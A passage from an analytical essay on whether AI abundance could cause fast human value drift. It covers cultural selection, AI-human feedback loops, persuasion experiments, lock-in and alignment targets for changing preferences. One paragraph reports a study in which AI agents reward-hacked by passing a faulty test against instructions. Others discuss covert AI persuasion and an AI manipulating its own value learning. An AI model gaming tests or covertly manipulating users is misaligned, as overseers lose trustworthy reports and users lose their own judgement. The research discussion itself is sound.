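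Hanson hopes selection will return, because it might end cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that digital minds would multiply faster than the economy could grow, so their wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy badly adapted cultures, as they once did among peasants. A reader asked why minds in a virtual world would suffer from disease. Hanson also warns that tight human control could prevent digital minds from forming their own cultures, so drift would continue. He considers this a neglected cost of AI safety work.

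Even if Hanson is right about the strength of this selection, it would favour whatever helped digital minds survive. Norms about feeding children or caring for the sick have no obvious use to a mind without a body. They would survive in a digital culture only if its members still cared about humans or depended on them.

### How AI changes the ideas it carries

AI can affect human norms without having a culture of its own, simply because people learn from it and it learns from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who all consult one AI system. They treat its answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly reflect what they already think. The AI then learns from their strengthened opinions. The group settles on a false belief if

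(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence grows on each trip from the users to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, evidence that counted once at the start counts about 117 times after 50 trips, and new observations can no longer correct the error. If it is 0.9, the old evidence fades and the group finds the truth.

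Qiu and colleagues also had a language model play 100 people who kept consulting a supposed expert that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, including whether a falling population is good for young people, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. That variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones, though the researchers aren't sure why. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

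This kind of feedback would work against drift by preserving the norms people already hold, whether or not they are useful. The model assumes that users keep observing something true that could correct them. But people have no such check on many norms, and under abundance they would be even less likely to learn from experience that a norm was harmful.

AI systems change a text in fairly predictable ways when they retell it many times. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts along chains of 100 AI agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept 34% of its details. The name of the city always survived, but quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. Nearly all the texts ended up sounding moderately confident, whether they had started out hesitant or overconfident.

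Another text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, the final versions kept fewer than one of the three views, and 41% no longer mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. Across the experiments, people found the retold texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured such changes in 50-step chains of older models. They scored texts on properties such as positivity and fitted a line to the results:

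final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains pull texts towards I/(1 − s), and the pull is strongest when s is near 0. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, a text that starts at 0 reaches 0.4 after one chain, 0.48 after two, and approaches 0.5 after many. Rude and abusive language disappeared especially quickly. The pull was stronger when models had more freedom, such as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it.

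These are attractors in Sperber's sense, but they don't come directly from human psychology. Perez and colleagues found that some of them moved when developers trained a model further to suit users. A company that trained its models to avoid abuse might therefore make public discussion more polite, even if nobody had campaigned for that norm. It might also make moral disagreements harder to notice, because the models would leave out who disagreed and why.

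It is less clear whether AI agents develop norms among themselves. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the site's agents interacted constantly but barely influenced one another, and that none remained influential for long. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) studied about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months and found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities. The two results are compatible, since a crowd can produce such patterns even if its members don't learn norms from one another.

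AI agents are more likely to break a rule when doing so gets their work accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test. They were instructed not to write code that passed the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone cheated by doing so. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. The researchers traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. None of these agents needed food or money, so a norm can come under pressure without scarcity if something rewards breaking it.

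### Which norms would lose their selector, and which would gain one

Premise 2 is true of some norms but not all. Thrift, punctuality and paid work would lose most of their functional selection, because most of it came from hunger and employment. Courage in war would lose its functional selection as machines replaced soldiers. Honesty and mutual help between neighbours would lose some, though people might still need one another for company and care.

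Other norms would come under new or stronger selection. The table shows what might select them, and when that selection would favour norms that are good for people.

| Selector | Norms it would affect most | When it would track human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever distributes income | Loyalty, protest, political freedom | If citizens can remove them from power |
| Rivalry between states | Control of AI, civil liberties | If powerful states still need contented citizens |
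| Differences in birth rates | Family size, contact with outsiders | Only by coincidence |
| Competition for attention | Religion, sex, status, the standing of AI | If people can tell what is good for them |
| The training of AI systems | Politeness, certainty, ways of arguing | If developers measure lasting effects on users |
| Competition among AI systems | Norms that AI systems follow themselves | If they depend on people or care about them |

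Selection by hunger didn't reliably favour norms that improved welfare either, since a village could feed itself by robbing its neighbours. But it did select against norms that left people unable to feed themselves, however well people defended those norms. Most of the new selectors impose no such minimum standard. A government can reward flattery for decades, and a company can profit from habits that its users regret.

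People have more control over some of these selectors than they had over the weather. They can make payments unconditional, for example, or require AI companies to measure whether users are better off a year later. But the selectors would already have begun to influence the values people use to make these choices.

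## How fast values could change

Governments and AI developers would have time to notice and respond if AI abundance changed people's values over several centuries, but they might not if the change took ten years. Premise 4 is that the change would be fast as well as large. Competition between groups takes centuries to spread a norm, so it can't make the change fast. A norm that has lost its advantage may fade in weeks or in centuries, depending on how often people copy one another. It is easier to estimate how fast values would change through chance, the arrival of new generations, sudden shifts in what people expect of each other, and persuasion by AI.

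### Chance

Bentley (2008), in *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary*, gives the arithmetic of neutral drift, in which learners copy people at random. If v is the share of people who hold a norm and N is the number of people, chance gives the next round's share a variance of v(1 − v)/N. The movements add up, so after t rounds a norm that started at 50% has typically moved by about

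√(0.25t/N)

as long as t is much smaller than N. The table shows the result after ten rounds.

| Number of people, N | Typical movement after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 points |
| 8,000,000,000 | 0.002 points |

In a population of a million, the typical movement would take about 40,000 rounds to reach 10 points, or about a million years at 25 years a round.

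However, a headcount can be badly misleading here. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, explain that the speed of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of a simple random-copying population that would drift equally fast. For a population of constant size it is

Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many learners each person influences. If everyone picks a role model at random from the whole population, σ² is close to 1 and Nₑ is close to N. But if a million people all copy from the same 100, those 100 influence about 10,000 learners each and everyone else influences nobody. The variance rises to about 10,000 and Nₑ falls to 100. A norm could then move 16 points in ten rounds, as it would in a village.

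Each trait has its own effective size, because people learn different things from different sources. Millions of separate families may teach table manners, while a few singers popularize new slang. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* adds that even harmful variants can become more common by chance when a few people have outsized influence.

AI could concentrate influence much further. If everyone took their view of a norm from one of five AI systems, and each system had an even chance of favouring it, support for the norm would typically move by 22 percentage points in a single round. This is an extreme case, because people also learn from one another and chatbots often present several views. The shifts also wouldn't be pure chance, because developers deliberately shape how their systems behave, but the public could still experience them as arbitrary.

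Some real traits seem to drift. *The Domain of the Replicators* (Lansing and Cox, 2011) describes a study by Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley of the most common baby names in the United States in each decade of the twentieth century. A few names were extremely popular and many were rare, in about the proportions expected if parents copied names at random and occasionally introduced new ones. Parents choose names with care, but their reasons apparently cancelled out across the whole country. Their reasons may not cancel out in smaller groups, such as the Brazilian parents who borrowed names from soap operas. The geneticist Marcus Feldman objected that the test assumes new variants appear in one particular way, so a good fit is weaker evidence of drift than it looks.

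In a reply to Lansing and Cox, Bentley and Hahn suggested that life online may be closer to random copying than anything before it, because sharing a link takes no effort or thought. That would matter little for a yes-or-no norm in a large population, but it could matter a great deal where new variants keep appearing. In Bentley's model, how quickly the most popular items are replaced depends much more on the rate of invention than on population size. Bentley found constant turnover among the top five keywords in two fields of social science, while the top keywords in two fields of physics settled down. Since AI can invent slogans, heroes and causes very quickly, a society's fashionable ideals might change every few months even if its basic rules about lying and stealing hardly changed.

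### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because people with different values grow up and take their place. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to find out how often people change their minds. They used General Social Survey data from 2006 to 2014, in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. When someone's first two answers differ, the third should match the second if they have changed their mind for good, but is as likely to match the first as the second if they just gave an odd answer once.

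One survey question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, 129, would have given the new answer again in the third survey. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. This may be an undercount, because the 129 could include some people who changed for good. Allowing for them raises the estimate to only about 37 people, or 1.6%.

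About 40% of the 183 questions showed no sign of lasting change in people's answers. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, under 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. The stable questions included many on abortion, race, gender and civil liberties. On a few subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

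This method can miss a change that moves everyone in the same direction, which matters for premise 4. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalyzed the same questions with a method that can detect such shifts. They examined 536 cases, each consisting of one question in one group of respondents. A model of stable views fitted best in 71% of cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were unclear. A model in which nobody changed for good and the average stayed the same fitted acceptably in 83% of cases. So large shared shifts were also rare, at least over four years.

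Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer-running surveys that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. It uses six such surveys to develop a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible. The end of paid work would be a major transition, and under AI abundance nearly everyone would go through it at around the same time. Kiley and Vaisey's data cover a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, and the questions with the most lasting change included confidence in banks and whether respondents thought they could find a good job. A large economic shock can evidently change adults' attitudes, though perhaps only on questions closely related to the shock.

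If adults never changed their minds, values could change only as fast as new adults replaced old ones. For example, 80% of existing adults might hold a norm that only 40% of new adults hold. If adult life lasts 60 years and there are equal numbers of adults at every age, one adult in 60 dies each year and a new one takes their place. The share of adults who hold the norm then falls by 40/60, or about 0.67, percentage points a year. It reaches 60% after 30 years and 40% after 60.

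If medicine extended adult life to 600 years, the share would fall by only 0.067 points a year and would still be at 78% after 30 years. Low birth rates would also slow the decline. If adult life lasted 60 years but only half as many people came of age as died, the share would at first fall by 0.33 points a year.

This arithmetic also limits how fast generational replacement can change values. Even if everyone who died had held the norm and every new adult rejected it, the share of adults who hold it would fall by no more than 1.67 percentage points a year in a stable population with 60-year adult lives. If a value changes faster than that, living adults must be changing their minds.

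### Fast changes and tipping points

In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Kiley and Vaisey report that three decades later the view had become so rare that the survey dropped the question. Support can't have fallen much faster than 1.4 points a year. This is below the limit for generational change, which could therefore in principle account for the whole decline.

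Opinion on same-sex marriage moved faster. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, or 1.6 points a year. Generational change alone could explain this rise only if almost everyone who died had been an opponent and almost every new adult a supporter. If, more realistically, 20% of the people who died and 80% of new adults were supporters, generational change would have added about 27 of the 44 points. Many Americans must therefore have changed their minds, and Vaisey and Kiley list some questions about gay rights as exceptions to their general finding.

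Opinion can move this quickly partly because people adjust to one another. The economist H. Peyton Young studied societies in which people usually follow the prevailing convention but occasionally do something else. If enough people happen to deviate at once, the rest do better by joining them, and the society moves to a new convention.

Such accidents are much more likely in small groups. If each member of a group deviates 10% of the time, and the convention changes when at least half deviate in the same round, a group of 10 will change about once in 600 rounds and a group of 20 about once in 140,000. A country would practically never change this way all at once, but it could change if small circles of friends or colleagues switched first and then influenced the people around them.

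A committed minority can change a norm without relying on luck. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment in which online groups of 20 to 30 people earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added participants who always used a different one. These participants could win over everyone else when they made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities failed.

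People don't grow up believing that a stranger's face has a particular name, so they give up such a convention far more easily than a religious duty or a rule against cruelty. The experiment is better evidence about norms that people follow mainly because others do. One example is the work norm in the invented town, which ended after only three jobs were lost, and abundance could create many more such cases. Nobody yet knows the threshold for a real moral norm, or how long a society would stay just short of it.

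AI could imitate a committed minority. In an online forum with 300 human members, 100 artificial accounts would make up a quarter of the total. They would have to pass as people whose approval mattered, which would be very hard in a village or a workplace.

### Persuasion by AI

AI systems now persuade people better than the best humans researchers have been able to recruit, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, most of them about British political issues. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, as well as professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than they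 did. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

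Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for a children's charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. These results fit Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most adults whose answers change go back to their earlier view.

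One conversation is also very different from years of using an AI assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

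The importance of a one-point shift in eight weeks depends on how much of it lasts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of AI's effect remained after a typical gap of ten months. If covert persuasion faded steadily at that rate, the total gain from a continuous campaign would level off at about 3.4 points, because new gains would only replace old ones as they wore off. But if 15% of every gain were permanent, the campaign would add about 1 point a year for as long as it ran, which is faster than the 0.67 points in the generational example. No experiment has lasted long enough to tell these two cases apart.

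Outside experiments, people can ignore AI that tries to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one American campaign used chatbots to contact voters in 2026, only 1.7% of those it targeted answered. Even if each person who answered had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in that year's midterm elections, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted in key races. The election result is weaker evidence than the low response rate, because many other things affect how people vote.

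It may also be a poor guide to a world of AI abundance. Voters ignore a campaign's text messages because they are busy and didn't ask for them. People with plenty of free time might choose to talk to an AI companion for hours a day, and they would see it as a friend or adviser instead of a campaigner.

Developers would have a lot of influence over the result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Instructing the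 AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Such an instruction would protect values less, because someone can argue for cruelty or against thrift without saying anything false.

Disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade may reduce its influence more than labelling its messages as AI-generated, which appears to make little difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this intention made a chatbot less persuasive, and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 British policy issues it tested.

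Not all of this persuasion would produce value drift. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. But a person who receives dozens of claims in a few minutes, some of them false, can't inspect them all, so a conversation may fall between the two.

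The experiments also leave out children, whose values are easiest to shape, because Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through online survey platforms. If AI tutors lowered the share of new adults who held a norm from 80% to 40%, the share of all adults who held it would fall at the generational rate of 0.67 percentage points a year, even if no adult changed their mind.

### What could hold values still

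Longer lives would slow change if old people kept their early views, but they might not keep them for 600 years. If 1% of a norm's holders abandoned it for good every decade, only about 55% of the original holders would still have it after 600 years.

AI could also help communities shut out the rest of the world. A strict religious community now has to find its own teachers, check its children's books and films, and watch whom the children talk to. Its young people may later struggle to find good jobs if they know too little about the outside world. AI could teach every subject without raising doubts about the community's beliefs, write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit those beliefs, and screen every message. If nobody needed a job, isolation would no longer make anyone poorer.

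As with the Amish, much would depend on how many children leave. If a community has just enough births to replace its members but 20% of each generation leaves, it shrinks to about 11% of its original size after ten generations. If only 2% leave, 82% rem​ains. If outside media became extremely good at exploiting people, parents would understandably want to isolate their children from it. Many would also rather protect their faith than find out whether it would survive further reflection, and they could choose an AI that helped them protect it.

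Institutions could keep values fixed on a larger scale. In the past, even a dictator who crushed all opposition grew old and had to rely on soldiers who might refuse orders and successors who might want something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. An institution could store a detailed description of its values, keep many copies to correct errors, and have AI systems interpret and enforce it. If the institution were also strong enough to defeat any rival, they think it could last for millions of years.

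More reliable successors could make a founder's values last much longer. In an invented example, if each new leader has a 90% chance of keeping the founder's values, those values have a 35% chance of surviving ten successions and almost no chance of surviving 100. If AI raised the chance to 99.9% each time, the values would have a 99% chance of surviving ten successions and a 90% chance of surviving 100.

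Lock-in of this kind requires an agreement or conquest that nobody has yet achieved, and AI systems that reliably do what the founders meant. An institution could also preserve a norm but not the value behind it. Citizens might follow the official rules for centuries out of fear or habit, even after they stopped believing in them.

Premise 4 is therefore plausible for some values and doubtful for others. Norms that people follow because their neighbours do could collapse within a few years, and norms that children learn from a few AI systems could change within a generation or two. The settled moral views of living adults would probably change more slowly, unless the end of work were a bigger shock than anything in the survey data. Some communities within a society could also barely change while the rest changed quickly.

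| Process | Likely timescale | What AI could change | Confidence in the timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a large population with many role models | Hundreds of thousands of years | Concentrate influence in a few sources, which speeds it up | High |
| Chance when everyone copies a few sources | One to ten rounds of copying | Make this situation more common | Medium, because nobody has measured how concentrated influence is for most norms |
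| New generations replacing old ones | 30 to 60 years | Slow it through longer lives, or widen the gap between generations through AI teaching | High |
| Lasting changes of mind among adults | Decades, but faster on some issues | Trigger them by ending the need to work | Medium |
| Tipping | A few years once it starts | Supply artificial minorities and weaken the penalties that support norms | Low, because nobody can predict the start |
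| AI persuasion | Minutes to take effect, months to fade | Make it cheap, constant and part of daily life | High for one conversation, low for years of use |
| Isolation and lock-in | Centuries or longer | Make both much easier to maintain | Low |

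## Can AI be aligned to human values that keep changing?

Premise 5 is that people today would, on reflection, reject the results of the change. An obvious objection is that our horror at what people may value in 2500 might not be trustworthy. Votes for women would have horrified most people in 1500, yet few people today regard them as a loss.

The objection shows that horror is a poor test. Someone who hated religious tolerance in 1500 may have believed that heretics led others to hell and that a country with two religions would fall into civil war. Without those beliefs, they might have accepted tolerance while caring about the same things as before. Other disagreements would have remained after any amount of explanation. A monk who thought people exist to worship God would probably still have considered a secular society a disaster after learning everything about it.

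From the monk's point of view, then, the loss of faith was value drift, though many people today are glad of it. Value drift is always relative to somebody's earlier values, and a change can be value drift without being bad. It still gives people who hold the earlier values a reason to resist, as it gave the monk and would give us.

### Why people's answers change

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant in January that the suffering of fish matters a lot, and in December that it hardly matters. The difference could have several explanations.

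- **Learning.** She has read evidence that fish feel less pain than she thought. She cares about pain as much as before.
- **Endorsed change.** She has spent the year nursing a parent and now puts people first. In January she would have understood this and accepted it.
- **Noise.** She was tired in December and would have given her old answer the next morning.
- **Value drift.** A companion app paid for by a fishing company has made her indifferent through flattery and repetition. In January she would have been appalled.

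The two answers are the same in every case, so an assistant that has nothing else to go on can't tell which it was.

In the last case, *value drift* comes partly from how the change happened. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Someone who finds jazz dull may come to love it by going to concerts with a friend, and can stop going at any time. A button that made everyone peaceful overnight would achieve more, but would give nobody a chance to refuse. People disagree about where advertising, schooling and military training fall between these two examples.

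Whose acceptance we ask for also matters. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values, and the parents approve of the changes. About 36% of the original values remain after 20 generations, and about 8% after 50. The first generation might reject the result completely, even though every generation of parents approved of the changes their children made.

### How steady moral judgements are

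Noise is easier to measure than value drift, because it shows up within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including expected years of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and number of violent crimes committed. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

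The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice was hard. Tossing a coin each time would have given a rate of about 34% to 38%, so the judgements were unsteady but far from random.

Some of the reversals may have been more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They found 147 people whose answers and overall approach were both fairly steady. Over time, these people relied more and more on whichever factor mattered most to them, either because they were working out what they really thought or because they were tired and took a short cut. Another 153 people were unsteady in both respects and kept changing how much weight they gave each factor.

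AI models trained on these choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady people than for the steady ones. In three tests out of four, the models also became less accurate as more questions passed since training. The participants were not doctors and no real patient's life depended on their answers, so professionals might be more consistent.

The study provides little evidence about how values change over decades, but it shows how hard such change would be to detect. Lasting changes of mind were rare in the American surveys described earlier. If answers to moral questions typically vary by 6% to 20% within two weeks, an assistant that treated every new answer as a lasting change would usually be wrong.

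### Freezing values or following them

A developer could avoid the problem of drift by aligning an AI system to the values people hold at one date, such as 2026, but the system would then ignore moral progress too. A system aligned to the values of 1500, for example, would still persecute heretics. The 2026 system would also have to guess what people that year would have thought about questions they had barely considered, such as whether parents may edit their children's temperament.

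Families face a similar choice when a relative has dementia. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether they should follow what the person used to care about or how the person sees things now. We don't normally hold people to values they have given up, but dementia can make people lose sight of what was important to them. The case for former values seems strongest when people lost them through illness rather than by thinking them over. By the same reasoning, the values of 2026 would have more authority over a society that lost them through manipulation than over one that replaced them through argument. Unlike the family, though, people in the manipulated society might not notice that anything was wrong.

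The alternative is to follow people's values as they change. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue for this in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, giving the example of a society that becomes more concerned about the environment. They also warn that people make short-term compromises. An employee who values honesty might withhold something from a client during a negotiation because a manager insists, then go back to being open. An assistant that updated too quickly would conclude that the employee no longer cared about honesty.

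A developer also has to decide whether an AI system should follow people's values or their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely deal with this difference, though a smoker may want a cigarette and still value good health. It describes one proposal, "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adjust an AI system as long as they don't break certain community rules. This protects the community's values from individual whims, but not from a change in the whole community.

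A system that follows current values may also help to cause the changes it follows.

### The car and the weather vane

In an online debate about alignment, one writer compared such a system to a self-driving car that has a weather vane on the front and drives wherever the vane points. The car's movement affects the vane, so the route may have little to do with the wind. The car might hold one course, swing back and forth or wander unpredictably.

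The writer imagined a future in which AI could help people change their own desires with drugs, brain implants or gene editing. People would choose a change, and the AI would help them make it and then serve the people they had become. After a thousand such steps, their values might have almost nothing in common with ours, even though nobody had been deceived or forced.

A superintelligence would reliably prevent this outcome only if its developers had chosen an alignment target that rules it out. If they had built it to serve whoever was alive at the time, it would have no reason to put our objections above those people's wishes. People who reply that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee and prevent the outcome are therefore assuming an answer to the question under debate, which is what target to choose.

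Another reply is that we should lock in our ultimate aims and let everything else change. On this view, new facts can show that we have chosen the wrong means, but they can't give us a reason to want different ends. But few people could list their ultimate aims. People also pay to change their own desires, for example by taking weight-loss drugs to reduce their hunger. Defenders of locking in our aims respond that these people are only serving a deeper aim, such as health. That may be true of hunger, but it is harder to say which deeper aim a religious convert serves by trying to become a different kind of person.

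The problem can also arise less dramatically, without brain implants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity's goals emerge from channels such as conversation, the press and trade, which AI now mediates. Even a modest bias could shift what people want if it acted on a whole population for years. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift" and suggests that people who deal with AI constantly may become more willing to let it act on its own. An AI system that makes many decisions for itself would then match human values better than before, without any change in its behaviour.

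### Whose preferences count when AI can change them?

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studied an early form of the problem, in which an AI that is still learning its values already has some and may manipulate the learning process to suit them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shifted attention to human preferences, which it models as part of the world the AI acts on, so any action may change how a person judges the next one.

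Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but after converting, he rates each further one at +100. Whether the system should show him conspiracy theories depends on whether it uses his ratings from before or after he converts.

| Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
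|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | It would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead | Later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob at the end | Converts him at once | His original wishes count for nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without AI | Leaves him alone | It can't help him become better than he would have been anyway |
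| Every possible Bob, who must all do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Does nothing | It often rules out everything useful |

An AI that holds to someone's original preferences can also influence them in ways they don't want. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and will keep pushing after he comes to hate that life. Making a system ignore the future is not always safer either, because a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take into account the trust it would lose.

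Carroll and colleagues compared eight targets and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or be too cautious to be much use. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a person the AI has changed for the better. Bob's ratings would be identical if the system had offered him an education he disliked at first and later valued. So no formula that uses only these ratings can distinguish value drift from growth, and somebody has to make a moral judgement about the influence itself.

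Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept this and try to govern the influence. They object that requiring every version of a person to benefit would probably make a real system do nothing most of the time. They would instead let AI affect what people want, as long as it doesn't set their immediate wants against their deeper commitments, distort their beliefs, manipulate them or leave them less capable, and as long as people endorse the result when they look back.

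The requirement that a person endorse the result offers less protection than it seems to, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily meet the requirement. The limits on manipulation and false beliefs would therefore have to protect him, and someone would have to decide how much of each to allow.

### When experience stops correcting people

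The DeepMind model introduced earlier extends this problem from one person to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that both learns and influences their values.

Suppose the values that would serve a user best in current conditions move at a steady speed v, as they might while a population slowly ages. Experience pulls the user towards these values with strength w. The assistant pulls the user towards its record of the user's past values with strength α, and it updates that record at rate λ.

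After a while, the user and the assistant's record both move at speed v, each some distance behind. The record moves at λ times its distance from the user, so that distance must be v/λ. The user has to move at speed v against the assistant's backward pull, which is α times the same distance. The pull of experience, w times the user's lag, must therefore equal v + αv/λ. This makes the lag

(α + λ)v / (λw)

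With the model's default parameters (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the user lags 0.08 behind the best-fitting values, twice as far as without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues, whose own concern is lock-in, prove that a stronger pull from the assistant always increases this lag when conditions are changing steadily.

AI abundance would weaken the pull of experience, w, which suggests a different use of the formula that they don't discuss. The table compares the default case with one where w is ten times smaller.

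| | w = 0.05 | w = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| User's lag behind the best-fitting values | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Assistant's distance from the user | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| How often the user relies on the assistant | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| User's welfare, as a share of the maximum | 99% | 28% |
| Steps needed to make up half the ground after a sudden change | 25 | 276 |

The user's welfare collapses, but the assistant fits the user as well as before, and the user trusts it as much. A company that tested whether its assistant understood its users' values would get an excellent result in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they expect flattery to make it harder to escape, because a user who feels understood has no reason to look elsewhere.

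However, the welfare figures assume that poorly fitting values still harm people. If abundance made every set of values equally good for people, welfare would be 100% in both columns. No values would fit best, so the lag would only measure the distance to an arbitrary point.

The lag matters if harm still occurs but people don't feel it in time to learn from it. Loneliness may build up over decades, and a falling population mostly affects people who are not yet born. Citizens might also lose the habit of controlling their government long before a bad government took advantage of that loss. Abundance might also end, as Hanson and Duvenaud expect. Survival would then suddenly depend on people's values again, after a long period in which nothing had kept those values suited to it.

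In one extension of the model, institutions adjust to what people already value, so people who cling to old values also slow change across the whole society. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society changes at a third of the speed it otherwise would, or about a twentieth if w is ten times smaller. This slowdown is the opposite of rapid drift and supports the earlier doubt about premise 4.

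Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights. The model also leaves out births and deaths, so it can't show what would happen as children grew up with different values from their parents.

### Targets that might not move

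Because present values are easy to influence, some proposals would align AI to something more stable. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. Only wishes that these idealised people largely shared would count.

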